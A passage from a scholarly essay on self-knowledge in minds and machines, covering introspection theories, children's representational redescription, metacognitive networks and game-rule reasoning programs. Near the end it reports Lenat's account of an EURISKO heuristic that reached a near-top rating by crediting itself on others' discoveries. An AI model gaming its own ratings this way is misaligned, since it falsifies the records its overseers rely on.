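Aaron Sloman has a different reason for denying that the camera program knows much about itself. He points out in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) that even a test of whether two registers hold the same value gives a program information about its own state. If that were enough for self-consciousness, nearly every program would be self-conscious. He considers such tests limited because the program uses the information once and then loses it, and because the information concerns very small details. A system that introspects in a more interesting sense has a part that runs alongside the others, observes them, and describes in general terms what they are doing. The system stores these descriptions in a form that can serve several purposes.

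The learning rule meets neither condition. A correction changes the weights slightly but leaves no record in them that a mistake occurred. Suppose the programmer adds a log of every mistaken label and a monitor that reads the log during the game. The monitor might find that 31 of the last 40 errors involved bishops facing away from the camera. The program could then use this finding to request a second camera angle, delay labelling such pieces, or warn its user. Sloman calls this combination of self-observation and intervention "metamanagement". It can cover only part of a system, because monitoring every process would require a monitor for each monitor, without end.

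The monitor needs terms such as "label" and "error" to state its finding, and these terms apply to representations, not to chess pieces. The log therefore involves metarepresentation, which the learning rule did not require. The log also lets the program treat a pattern in its own sorting as a topic, which it could not do before.

Which of its own states a system can observe depends on its design. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, describe architectures that can attend to some intermediate results of their own perception and acquire information about them, but not to others. A fast control loop may use data to steer the system's movements, then overwrite the data before anything else can read them. Understanding speech involves several levels of analysis, including sounds, parts of words, and grammar. All normal speakers use every level, but only expert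 linguists can easily become aware of them all. These are plausible cases of concepts that one part of a system uses but the rest cannot access, and the linguists' awareness suggests that training can sometimes make such concepts accessible.

A system can also observe one of its states and describe it incorrectly. Chrisley and Sloman discuss qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. They propose that the word refers to whatever states in a person's information processing cause her to talk about qualia. She may wrongly believe that these states are simple and indescribable and still be talking about them, just as ancient people with false theories about gold were still talking about gold. The camera program's monitor could make a similar mistake. It might group pieces by their scores, attach a tag to the highest group, and report that these pieces share a simple "knightish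 look". The tag would refer to a real internal state that caused the report, but that state is a weighted sum of many features of an outline. A system can therefore have beliefs about its own concept without knowing the conditions it uses to sort.

### How things appear

In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagines a robot that pushes a stick into a pool of water. Its vision system reports that the stick has bent. The robot then feels the stick, finds it straight, and prints a correction stating that the stick never bent. It still can't say that the stick *appeared* bent. To do so, it would have to remember its first report, which is easy to arrange, and also treat the output of its vision system as information about the vision system. McDermott calls this "introspective access" to a module, in contrast to "normal access", in which the output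 is used only as information about the world.

Archer fish, which shoot down insects with drops of water, spend their lives looking up through the surface. McDermott suggests that evolution built a correction for the distortion into their vision, so that nothing looks bent to them. Similarly, after the camera program has learned from a mistake about a bishop, it labels similar bishops correctly but keeps no record that they used to look like knights. McDermott thinks that brains with more general ways of making sense of data benefit from keeping the false reading, because someone who knows when her eyes mislead her can predict the truth the next time. The program with the log has this advantage, because it can treat the label "knight" on a piece that faces away as weak evidence and wait for the piece to move.

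The computer scientist Donald Perlis describes the same change for beliefs in *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997). You see that John has grey hair and believe he is old. Later you learn that he is 25 and went grey early. "John is old" then becomes something you once thought, which you can compare with the facts. Perlis likens this to putting a sentence in quotation marks. The belief, which had been a way of representing the world, becomes an object of thought, located in the thinker.

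Perlis cites an experiment in which children see a closed candy box and say that it contains candy. An adult then shows them that it contains pencils. When asked what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, three-year-olds say "pencils", while four-year-olds correctly say "candy". The younger children may be unable to represent a belief as a belief or, as Perlis allows, may just have forgotten what they thought. Either way, they can correct their answer about what the box contains, as the robot corrects its report about the stick, without being able to say what their error was.

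A system that represents its past errors as errors has some kind of self-model, but self-models are quite ordinary under McDermott's definition. McDermott defines a model as a computation that a system uses to predict how something behaves, and a self-model as one that predicts the system's own behavior. A computer that keeps an inventory of office furniture has a self-model if it lists itself and predicts that someone will replace it in six months. The monitor's statistics about bishops are also a self-model in this sense, and neither machine needs a thought like "this is me".

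Introspective access is also limited. McDermott imagines asking a robot how it knows that a house in a picture is green. The robot can say only that the house looks like other green things, because judgments of similarity are the only link between its colour processing and its speech. With a different link, it might report three numbers from its colour filters, but then it could not say how it tells one number from another. The same limit applies to the camera program. If the monitor receives labels but not weights, it can detect that certain bishops look like knights, but it may never identify which part of the outline is responsible. A second routine that reads the weights could do so if it also had a record of which feature each weight multiplies.

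### Availability and self-monitoring

Theories of consciousness differ on whether a mental state must include, or come with, a representation of oneself. According to higher-order theories, of which David Rosenthal's is the best known, a person's mental state is conscious only if she represents herself as being in that state. Consciously seeing a knight requires both a visual state that represents the knight and a thought that one is seeing it. The camera program has only the visual state. Adding the log gives it something closer to the thought, a record that its classifier labelled a certain piece a knight, although the record does not refer to the program as "I".

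Even if this theory is true, a person may not need to represent herself to reason about the rule for knights, since she might do some of that reasoning unconsciously. Having the higher-order thought is also not enough to make the concept her topic. On Rosenthal's theory, a player who consciously sees a knight has a thought about her own seeing, but her attention can be entirely on the game.

Dehaene and colleagues separate two kinds of processing that they think the word "consciousness" conflates. The first, C1, is global availability, the central idea of global workspace theory. The brain selects a piece of information, and many different processes, including speech, can then use it. The second, C2, is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about its own processing, such as how likely its answer is to be correct. They argue that either can occur without the other. Typists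 slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they do not notice the mistake, which suggests monitoring without availability. People can also recall and report a memory without an accurate sense of how reliable it is, which is one way they form false memories.

If C1 and C2 are independent, a system could make a content available to all its processes without representing it as its own. A programmer could give the camera program C1 for its labels by sending "knight on f3" to the routines that choose moves, evaluate the position and answer the user's questions. This would make a judgment about one piece available, but not the weights that produced the label, or even the general rule for how knights move, unless the programmer sent those as well. A system can therefore use a concept in many available judgments without the concept itself being available.

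C2 is harder to apply because its definition doesn't match its examples. Dehaene and colleagues characterise it as "the ability to reflexively represent oneself", and they treat error detection as an especially clear case. Yet neither mechanism they propose for error detection includes a representation of a self. Two circuits that disagree can trigger a signal, just as the camera program's two labels do. Their evidence from infants has the same problem. Eighteen-month-olds who have pointed to one of two boxes wait longer for the toy if they chose correctly, and Dehaene and colleagues conclude that infants monitor their own mental states. Carruthers's approach suggests a simpler explanation, that infants who remember the toy in the box more clearly expect it more strongly. The camera program has a little C2 if the term covers any process that tracks whether a system's answers are right. If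 C2 requires the system to represent itself, the program has none, and it is doubtful whether the typists' slowing is an example.

Dehaene has since described C2 in more demanding terms. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that a system must have a model of its own capacity in order to route information appropriately, and must be able to report to itself what it knows and where it went wrong. They connect this to Rosenthal's theory and to Michael Graziano's proposal that the brain contains a simplified model of its own attention. If routing requires such a model, then availability depends partly on self-monitoring. This fits poorly with the earlier view that the two are independent, and with the commentary's own suggestion that a language model has C1 without C2 before its final training.

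### Strong self-reference

Perlis takes the most demanding position, regarding most self-reference as weak. A sentence such as "This sentence has five words" refers to itself only because readers interpret it that way. A robot named Ralph may store the sentence "Ralph is American" and use the name to order a part for Ralph's broken arm, but it could order an arm for a robot named Sue in the same way. Adding "I am Ralph" to its memory just gives it another sentence to interpret. As a rough guide, Perlis says that a system refers to itself strongly through an action if it models its performance of the action, this modelling is part of the performance, and the model represents the modelling as part of the performance. His example is a person who says, "I am now speaking English." In 1997, he knew of nobody who had tried to build a machine that refers to itself strongly.

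Perlis argues that robots will need this ability to meet deadlines. Suppose a robot, Ralph, must have a new arm within 24 hours. He has to stop planning in time to order one, so he must keep track of how long the planning takes. Keeping track also takes time, and a further process to monitor the tracking would take more. Perlis concludes that Ralph must treat all of this as the activity of one system that is reasoning about itself, including the reasoning it is doing at that moment.

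The regress is real, but there are simpler ways to stop it than giving the system a model of how it budgets its time. In a timed game, the camera program might have to choose between labelling a piece at once and waiting for another frame. The programmer could reserve ten milliseconds of the total time for this choice in advance and set a timer to cut the process off if it ran over.

McDermott describes a robot that is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse and tries to predict what will happen to itself. It cannot simulate itself completely, because the simulation would have to include the simulation. So it treats its next action as undecided, works out that it will survive only if it rolls away, and rolls away. This requires a symbol for the robot that its predictions treat differently from symbols for other objects, which is much less than strong self-reference.

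Even if Perlis is right about deadlines, his argument is about how a system manages its own activity, and examining a concept may not involve that. A diagnostic program on another computer could read the camera program's weights, find which part of a bishop's outline causes the confusion, and correct the error. It would then be representing another system's representation. If the same routine were moved into the camera program, the weights would be the program's own, but every step of the analysis would be the same. The result could then affect what the program did next, for instance by making it wait before labelling a bishop that faced away. The routine would need a connection to the part of the program that assigns labels, but a programmer can add one without giving the program a concept of itself.

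## Studies of how people gain access to knowledge they already use

A programmer can give a program access to its own weights by adding a connection. Children, without any such intervention, come to explain and deliberately change things that at first they could only do. A child who has learned a piano tune by heart may at first have to start over whenever someone interrupts her. Later she can start in the middle, leave out a passage or use one in another tune.

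The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith called the process behind such changes "representational redescription". In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), she explains that information in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system. This information begins as part of a procedure for doing something. Once the procedure works well, the mind re-encodes some of the information in it in a form that other processes can use, while keeping the original procedure.

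### Levels of access

Karmiloff-Smith distinguished four levels at which the mind can represent knowledge. At level I (for "implicit"), knowledge is part of a procedure whose steps run in a fixed order, and other procedures cannot use its parts. At level E1, the mind has re-encoded the knowledge in a simpler form that it can relate to other knowledge, but the person is not aware of it and cannot state it. At E2, the person is aware of it but cannot put it into words, and at E3 she can. Her book *Beyond Modularity* (1992) illustrates the step from level I to E1 with a zebra. Redescribing the zebra as a "striped animal" discards most of the visual detail but lets the mind connect it with a zebra crossing.

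If level E1 exists, a concept can be an object of processing for someone who can say nothing about it. The main evidence is a 1986 study of how French-speaking children use articles and possessives (words like "the", "a" and "my"). According to Thomas and Johnson, in their *Introduction* to a collection of Karmiloff-Smith's papers, children began to choose the right words between four and five. Later they started to correct themselves in mid-sentence, and later still they could explain their choices. One child, aged eight years and four months, explained that they had said "the book" because there was only one book among the objects.

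Self-correction alone is weak evidence for E1, because even the camera program catches its own errors. In *Representational Redescription*, the cognitive scientist James McClelland (2021) describes more telling evidence from the same study. In French, "un mouchoir" means both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". A child who had used the phrase correctly for both might start using the nonstandard "un de mouchoir" for exactly one, and later stop. She was marking a difference between the two meanings that the correct phrase does not show. Some process must therefore have compared the two uses of "un", although she could not yet explain the difference.

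Much less evidence supports separating E2 from E3. *Beyond Modularity* treats the two together because the experiments had not tested for awareness without words.

### Balancing blocks

In an earlier study, *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder (1974) gave children wooden blocks to balance on a narrow metal bar. Some blocks were heavier at one end because of their shape or a weight hidden inside. The researchers compared three age groups and watched how each child's approach changed during the session.

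Four- and five-year-olds balanced the blocks by feel, sliding each one along the bar, letting go and catching it, until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse in some respects. They believed that things balance in the middle, so they kept trying the middle first, even with weighted blocks. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider each block before placing it, and some explained that one side is sometimes heavier than the other.

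Karmiloff-Smith concluded that learning continues after a child masters a task, and that the child may get worse at it while forming a deeper understanding. She saw the same pattern in the English past tense, where children first say "thought", then sometimes "thinked", and finally "thought" again. Both the first and the last "thought" would count as correct on a test, but by the end the child has a general rule and knows that this verb is an exception.

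But the six-year-olds' belief that blocks balance in the middle may not have come from re-encoding the younger children's skill. The younger children relied on the pull they felt rather than on the middle of the block, and this works for weighted blocks, where the belief is wrong. Karmiloff-Smith could reply that redescription discards detail, and that most things a child balances by feel do balance near the middle. But a child could also have formed the belief by looking at symmetrical objects, without drawing on her skill. She would then have two representations of balance, and the belief would not be a redescription of the skill.

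### Drawing a man who does not exist

Drawing is a better test because the experimenter can ask a child to alter the procedure itself. In *Constraints on representational change* (1990), Karmiloff-Smith asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house, a man and an animal, and then one of each "that does not exist". Children aged four to six changed the size or shape of a part, or left a part out. Children aged eight to ten also moved parts around and added parts from other categories, such as wings on a house or a horse's legs on a man.

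Karmiloff-Smith proposed that the younger children could only run their drawing procedure from beginning to end, like a pianist who has to start the tune again. But they might just have had fewer ideas, so she asked another eight young children to draw a man with two heads. Seven of them gave each head its own body, with arms and legs. Thomas and Johnson report that the children worked slowly and kept starting again because they were dissatisfied with the result.

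Later researchers found young children more flexible than this. *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior* (Picard and Vinter, 2007) reviews the studies. When experimenters repeated the original, vague request, children began to mix categories only at about nine or ten, as Karmiloff-Smith had reported, but much younger children could do it when asked for something specific. Five-year-olds could also interrupt a familiar drawing to add something new. The vague request therefore seems to have tested, in part, whether children could think of a change.

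It is less certain whether children draw the parts in a fixed order. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, recorded the order of every element and found little rigidity, while Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997) recorded only the basic elements and found more rigidity. Zhi and colleagues also asked three- and four-year-olds to draw a man with two heads. Most kept to their usual order whether they succeeded or not. Those who succeeded added the second head early, and those who failed tended to draw two complete men.

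Picard and Vinter followed this up with 240 children aged five to nine, who drew things such as a house with wings or a house that had turned into a boot. Some children worked from imagination and others from clay models, photographs or line drawings. Older children drew more inventively and completed less of their usual routine before departing from it, but they were not much more willing to reorder it. This supports a limited version of the original claim, that young children find it hard to break off a routine early but can do so. Karmiloff-Smith herself had already withdrawn the claim that a child cannot interrupt the routine.

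Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up this set of phases and levels too. Thomas and Johnson list several problems that the theory leaves open, including how redescription differs from ordinary learning. Another is that adults who have mastered the syntax of their language mostly cannot state its rules, although on her account success triggers redescription. The ages and the mechanism are therefore doubtful. The finding that has lasted is that children can do something successfully before they can vary how they do it, and can vary it before they can explain it.

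### "The Cognizer's Innards"

In the late 1980s psychologists began to model children's learning with connectionist networks, small forerunners of today's neural networks. McClelland trained one on problems about a balance scale with weights at various distances from the centre. Like children, it first favoured the side with more weights and only later took distance into account. McClelland recalls that Karmiloff-Smith told him after a talk in 1987 that he had modelled the implicit part of the problem and left out the more important part.

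In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that simple networks are good models of level I but not of the levels above it. A trained network's knowledge of a task is mixed together in its connection weights, and no other process takes those weights as input. Children go on to redescribe what they have learned, but the network's learning stops at this stage.

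Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky had devised a way of "skeletonizing" a trained network by removing the units that contribute least. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also suggested that a machine might get further by skeletonizing a copy of its network, so that the original could go on performing the task while other processes worked with the smaller copy.

The psychologist Adele Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, doubted that this would be enough. A simple network can produce the result of a three-step procedure without going through three steps. Its weights may merge the steps, and removing units does not obviously separate them again.

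Abrahamsen also offered a different explanation of the drawings. She imagined a girl, Paloma, who uses her concepts of a head, arms and legs to build a procedure for drawing a person. With practice the procedure becomes automatic and loses its links to those concepts. Later Paloma gains a general ability to match the concepts to parts of the procedure, so she can find the step that draws a leg and leave it out. On this account, she has acquired a new process that works on old representations and does not need a redescribed copy of them. Carassa and Tirassa (1994) argued similarly that Karmiloff-Smith's model is about how people use knowledge rather than how they represent it.

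It is hard to choose between these explanations from children's drawings, since both predict that Paloma will learn to leave out a leg. Abrahamsen saw a problem with her own explanation. A general new process should help with every kind of task at once, but Karmiloff-Smith held that each domain develops on its own schedule. Someone who could look inside the system could test the explanations more directly. If Paloma has a redescribed copy, damaging it should leave her ordinary drawing intact but stop her from varying it. There would be no such copy to damage if she had only the original procedure and a process that reads it.

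A system by Andrew Lampinen and McClelland (2020) holds knowledge in a form that other processes can work on. One pattern of activations specifies, through an intermediary network, the connection weights of a second network that performs the task. Because the pattern consists of activations, a further network can transform it. After practice on some games, the system could turn a pattern for winning a new game into a pattern for losing it, and the second network then played to lose. The representation that the system alters is therefore the one that controls its play. But in this system the pattern comes first and produces the weights, whereas a child supposedly extracts the representation from a skill already mastered. McClelland adds that Lampinen arranged the whole process, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children start it themselves.

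### Whether redescription needs words

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that language depends on a capacity for redescription, which some animals without language may share. In *Learning and Labeling* (1993), Dennett replies that redescription depends on language. There he gives his example of a dog that cannot consider its concept of a cat, and he also proposes how children become able to consider their own concepts.

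In Dennett's account, a mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" to a child who does not yet understand the words. The child repeats them when she approaches the stove, and at other times too. She gets into the habit of commenting on her own activities with half-understood sounds. These sounds become familiar enough to stand out in memory, and she can recall them when no stove is in the room. In time she drops the sounds and keeps silent labels, which Dennett identifies with concepts that a person can examine.

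Dennett considers it essential that a label can exist before anyone understands it. He compares it to a high-speed photograph. The camera records an event without understanding it, and a scientist can later study the picture at leisure and find patterns that nobody could see at the time. A label must also be distinctive. Someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key can put a tick on each one they have checked, but a faint smudge would be useless because boxes pick up smudges anyway.

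Dennett calls these ideas speculative but testable. Karmiloff-Smith's experiments cannot test them, because all the children could already talk. A child who says "un de mouchoir" cannot explain what she is doing, but she may be able to compare two uses of a word only because she has words. Studies of infants and animals would be more informative, as would studies of machines that alter their procedures without having learned any language.

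### A network that bets on another network

Psychologists have also studied whether adults can access knowledge they use. In experiments that Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, people memorised strings of letters without being told that a set of rules had generated them. They then judged whether new strings followed the rules. Their judgments were better than chance, but they could say little about the rules.

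Such results do not establish that people used the rules without access to them. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau argued in 1990 that participants might have learned only which pairs of letters go together. If so, the experimenter asked about rules the participants did not use, and they might have done better if asked about pairs.

Having people bet on their answers avoids the need to ask them the right question. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had people make a decision and then stake a small or large amount on it. One participant had blindsight. Brain damage had blinded him in part of his visual field, but he could still guess well above chance whether something had appeared there. He often failed to bet high when he was right, and so did people who had learned a set of letter rules. One weakness of the method is that a cautious person may bet low on an answer she has good reason to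 trust.

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali built neural networks that make such bets. In a 2007 model, one network learns to recognise digits. A second network receives the first one's internal activations and learns to bet high, rather than low, when the first network is right. In a 2010 paper, *Know Thyself*, they used related models to reproduce human results, including those from the studies of the blindsight patient and the letter rules.

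The models show that performance and betting can vary separately. If the second network learns badly, its bets become poor, but the first still recognises digits just as well. The models also show that a system can learn to judge its own answers from its internal states, without receiving the digit as a separate input.

But the second network learns very little about the first. It outputs a bet on one answer, so it could not name the features that the first network uses for a 7, compare them with those for a 1 or change them. In these respects it is much like a probe built permanently into the system. Cleeremans and his colleagues call what it learns "metarepresentation" because it concerns the state of another network. Carruthers's account of the monkeys suggests the more modest reading that the second network just associates certain patterns of activity with a high bet. On either reading,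 it monitors answers without making a concept available for anything else.

### Baars and the assumptions behind experience

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), the psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory, which centres on the availability that Dehaene and colleagues call C1. He described the mind as many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, that run at the same time and without awareness. Each is efficient at its own job but has limited contact with the rest. They compete to place information in a workspace that holds very little, and its contents are broadcast to all of them. For Baars, these broadcast contents are what a person is conscious of. Anthropic's researchers later looked for a similar arrangement in language models.

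Baars also gave an important role to what he called contexts, unconscious structures that shape the contents of experience without being among them. Suppose someone reads in a chess report that a bishop stood beside the king. She pictures two chess pieces and does not notice that she has chosen between two meanings of "bishop". If she then reads that the bishop blessed the crowd, she realises what she had assumed. Baars held that presuppositions in general go unnoticed while events conform to them and may become contents of consciousness when something violates them.

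People do not always notice an assumption when it is violated. The psychologist Adelbert Ames designed a room with a sloping floor and slanting walls that looks rectangular through a peephole. When a person walks from one back corner to the other, most viewers see her grow or shrink instead of noticing their assumption that the room is rectangular.

After someone explains the trick, the viewer can state the assumption, reject it and reason about it, but the room still looks rectangular to her. The belief she can examine is evidently not the representation that determines what she sees. In the bishop example, however, once the reader notices her assumption, she interprets the earlier sentence differently. People can therefore revise some assumptions after noticing them, but can only describe others without changing their effect.

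Baars and Karmiloff-Smith give almost opposite accounts of how people become aware of hidden knowledge. Baars emphasises violated expectations, whereas Karmiloff-Smith emphasises success. The two accounts are compatible if a surprise makes a person notice one assumption at a particular moment, while redescription reorganises a skill over months or years. Thomas and Johnson report that Karmiloff-Smith, in her last papers, suggested that the brain might redescribe knowledge through a global workspace, because it lets specialised systems exchange information.

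### From people to machines

People can apply a concept well without being able to examine it, so applying a concept well does not prove that a machine can examine it. The human evidence does not show how often machines have one ability without the other, or whether a machine would acquire them in the order that children do.

Some of the tests can be adapted to artificial systems. The two-headed man task is a good model because it requires changing one part of a familiar procedure and keeping the rest. An equivalent would be to tell a chess-playing system that knights may no longer move backwards, and see whether it adjusts its play without retraining. The drawing studies also suggest making the request specific, because a system that fails when asked for "an unusual game" may only have failed to think of one.

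Passing the test would not show whether the system had altered its usual procedure or switched to a second one. Psychologists can rarely tell which of these a child has done, but researchers can test an artificial network by disabling the representation it uses for ordinary knight moves and checking whether the altered moves also go wrong.

Verbal explanation is the sign of access that transfers least well from children to language models. In the children Karmiloff-Smith studied, it came last, after years of practice, so an eight-year-old's explanation of how she uses "the" is good evidence that she has access to that knowledge. A language model may instead have learned its explanation from a grammar book.

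## Hand-written programs that can or cannot read their own definitions

A person can read a hand-written program's code to check whether its answers about a rule come from the rule it actually uses. Two chess programs can generate the same knight moves even if only one of them lets another routine work on the rule that generates those moves.

### One rule in two programs

In the first program, the knight's move exists only as eight instructions inside the move generator. Each one tries one square, and no other routine can read these instructions.

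The second program stores the pair (1, 2) and three operations: change the sign of the first number, change the sign of the second, and swap the two. The move generator combines these operations to turn the pair into all eight knight moves whenever it needs them. A separate reasoning routine reads the same pair.

With a table of eight offsets, a routine has to add up each one to find that a knight always changes colour. Here it needs only one sum. The square (x, y) is dark when x + y is even and light when it is odd, and a piece that moves by (a, b) lands on a square with the sum

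(x + a) + (y + b) = (x + y) + (a + b)

so the colour changes exactly when a + b is odd. For the knight, 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The other seven moves need no separate check, because changing the sign of a number never turns an odd sum into an even one, and swapping two numbers leaves their sum the same. If the program alters the pair to (1, 3), which describes the camel, the sum is 4, so the colour never changes. The move generator reads the altered pair too, so the program can play with camels straight away.

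The first program could still discover facts about its knight rule without reading it. A routine could put a knight on each of the 64 squares in turn, call the move generator, and find that all 336 moves it returns take the knight to a square of the other colour. But the routine could not replace the 2 in the rule with a 3, because the generator accepts only a position as input. Programs of either design could therefore establish that knights always change colour. A better way to tell the designs apart is to ask the program to play with a knight that moves one square further, provided that the programmer did not prepare for that request.

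### Programs that receive the rules of a game

When people write a program for a single game, they do much of the analysis themselves. Barney Pell, then a computer scientist at Cambridge, wanted programs to do that analysis. His *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (1992) describes a generator that invents games resembling chess, checkers and Shogi (Japanese chess). Programmers can't prepare a program for a game that doesn't exist yet, so the program has to work from the rules it receives.

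Pell's rule language defines a knight the same way the second program does, by a leap of (1, 2) and three symmetries. Keeping only the left-right symmetry gives the Shogi knight, which has two moves, both forward. The language cannot easily express castling or *en passant*, two special chess moves that Pell found too idiosyncratic to generalise. A program that reads its rules in this language can reason only about what the language can express.

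The language also allows a board to be a cylinder, on which a piece that goes off the right-hand edge comes back on the left. This affects the derivation about colours. If the board has eight files, crossing the edge changes the file number by an extra 8, which is even, so the knight still changes colour. If it has seven files, a knight on (7, 1) can move to (1, 3). Both sums, 8 and 4, are even, so the knight stays on the same colour. A routine that read only the pair (1, 2) would get this wrong, so it must also read the definition of the board.

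Pell's own program for these games was METAGAMER. According to his doctoral thesis, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), it analyses a game's rules to work out, among other things, how much each piece is worth. He believed it was the first program to derive useful piece values directly from the rules of different games.

Pell's newsgroup thread *deriving piece values from mobility* (1993) shows what the program did with the knight. The mathematician Noam Elkies had pointed out that a bishop is worth less than its number of moves suggests, because it can never leave squares of one colour. Pell replied that METAGAMER compensates for this by also counting the squares a piece could reach eventually, with less weight for those that take more moves. The figures he posted fit the formula

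M(s) = Σ_t (1/2)^d(s,t)

where d(s,t) is the number of moves the piece needs to get from square s to square t on an empty board. For a bishop in the centre, this gives 1 + 13/2 + 18/4 = 12. The other 32 squares add nothing because the bishop cannot reach them. A knight in the centre has only 8 immediate moves, but it can reach every square within four moves, so its total is higher: 1 + 8/2 + 26/4 + 24/8 + 5/16 ≈ 14.8. METAGAMER combined such figures with ordinary counts of moves and valued the knight at 39.9, the bishop at 44.7, the rook at 68.5 and the queen at 95.7.

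METAGAMER thus derived from a stored definition something that the definition did not state. Yet in this calculation it never formed the general statement that a bishop stays on one colour. That fact only lowered a sum, so the program could not have given it as the reason for the bishop's value. Pell meant the format to support more than this, and announced the *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0* as suitable for "machine learning and meta-reasoning".

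### Proving facts from the rules

Later researchers built programs that do derive general statements. They used the Game Description Language (GDL), which a Stanford group led by Michael Genesereth developed for an annual competition between general game players. A GDL description states the rules of a game as logical clauses that define, for example, which moves are legal and what the next position will be. In *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*, Thielscher calls the ability to reason logically about such a description a basic requirement for a general game player.

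In *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing*, Schiffel and Thielscher showed how a program can prove that a statement holds in every position a game can reach, without searching through all those positions. The program checks that the statement is true at the start. It then checks that if the statement is true in some position, it is still true after every player makes a legal move. For each check, the program adds the opposite of the claim being checked to the rules and searches for an example consistent with both. If there is none, the check succeeds.

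The first attempt to prove that a cell in tic-tac-toe never holds two marks failed. The search found a position in which it was both players' turn, so both could mark the same cell. No actual game reaches such a position, but nothing in the proof ruled it out. After the program had proved that it is always exactly one player's turn, it could use that fact to complete the proof. In the game Knightthrough, the corresponding proof took about 51 seconds. For five of the twelve games in the results, including checkers and Othello, the program exceeded a one-gigabyte memory limit.

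This method deals with one position at a time, but the claim about knights and colours concerns two successive positions. *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing*, by Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher, extends the method to claims of that kind. In a knight's tour, a puzzle in which a single knight moves on every turn, the claim would be that a knight on a dark square now will be on a light square next. The prover would probably not use the fact that 1 + 2 is odd, because it fills in the rules with every possible square. Somebody would also have to propose the claim, because the method tests statements but doesn't choose them.

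Haufe and colleagues point out that other successful players accept such facts without proof if they never see them violated in random matches. A routine in the first chess program could learn in roughly the same way that a knight's move always changes the colour of its square, except that it could check all 336 moves, while a general game player sees only a sample.

Reading a game's rules can also reveal that they differ from what their author intended. Haufe and colleagues give an example from Quarto, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a sixteen-cell board. The game should end when no cell is blank. A small change in wording produces a clause that looks equivalent but ends the game as soon as any cell is *not* blank, which happens after the first piece is placed. A GDL description of Othello with a similar defect disrupted the 2006 competition. A program could have found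 the mistake by reasoning from the actual clauses, but not by reciting the intended rule.

This advantage depends on the player using the same clauses to choose its moves. METAGAMER first translates the rules it receives into a more efficient representation. If such a translation contained a mistake, the program could prove true statements about the original rules while playing a slightly different game. Changing the original text during a game would also not affect its moves unless it translated the text again. The second chess program cannot have this problem, because both of its routines read the same pair.

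### Production rules and declarative facts

Soar and ACT-R, two programs for modelling human thought, each contain some definitions they can read and others they cannot. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s, and John Anderson led the development of ACT-R. Both use production rules, each of which has an "if" part and a "then" part. The program compares the "if" parts with the contents of a small working memory (in ACT-R, a set of buffers). When a rule matches, its "then" part changes those contents.

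One such rule could propose moving a knight from (x, y) to (x + 1, y + 2) when the goal is to list moves. Other rules can respond to the proposal, but they cannot examine the rule that made it, because they match only against working memory and the rule is not there. Declarative facts, by contrast, can be retrieved into working memory. If the program stores the fact that knights leap by 1 and 2, one rule can retrieve it, another can add the two numbers, and a third can record that the sum is odd.

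In ACT-R, practice turns facts into rules, the reverse of the redescription that Karmiloff-Smith saw in children. When two rules repeatedly apply one after the other, the program can merge them and build into the new rule any fact that the first one retrieved. A simulated beginner might look up the numbers 1 and 2 for every knight move, while a simulated expert would have a rule with the numbers already in it. The expert may still have the original fact, but changing it to 1 and 3 would not change the new rule. The program would then reason correctly about camels but move its knights as before.

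Rules in Soar and ACT-R cannot read one another because the designs reflect a theory about people, who often cannot describe the steps of a practised skill, not because computers couldn't do it. The software that runs either system has to read every rule to apply it, much as Cummins's interpreter reads the instructions of a chess program. A programmer could copy the text of the rules into working memory, but the program would then be a different model of the mind.

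### Programs that rewrite their own concepts

Douglas Lenat described a program called AM in his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It kept a record for each concept, with entries such as its definition, examples and generalisations. The definition was a short program in Lisp, a language in which programs are lists that other programs can take apart. AM could therefore run a definition to test whether something was an example of the concept, and edit the same definition to make a new concept.

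One of AM's definitions treated two lists as equal if their first items were equal and the rest of the lists were equal too. AM tried this on many pairs of lists, and hardly any passed. It then applied a heuristic for loosening such strict definitions and removed the comparison of first items. The remaining test takes one item at a time off each list and checks that both run out together, so it accepts any two lists of the same length. From there AM arrived at numbers, then arithmetic, and eventually prime numbers.

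In "Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work" (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of this success to Lisp, arguing that a small change to a short mathematical definition in Lisp often gives another meaningful definition. The two chess programs differ in the same way. Almost any change to the pair (1, 2) in the second program gives a usable new piece, while a random change to the eight instructions in the first would often give a lopsided piece or a program that does not run. In another 1984 paper, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account did not match the program and that some of the discoveries depended on specific guidance from him. Their criticism weakens the claim that AM discovered mathematics by itself, but not the claim that it edited the definitions it used.

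AM could not edit its heuristics. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored its heuristics in the same kind of record as its other concepts and could rewrite both. It also rated each heuristic by the discoveries it had contributed to. Lenat reported that one heuristic EURISKO had created quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. He found that it searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of contributors. EURISKO's records about its heuristics affected what it did next, but it could not adequately check whether those records were true.

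### Access to a computation while it runs

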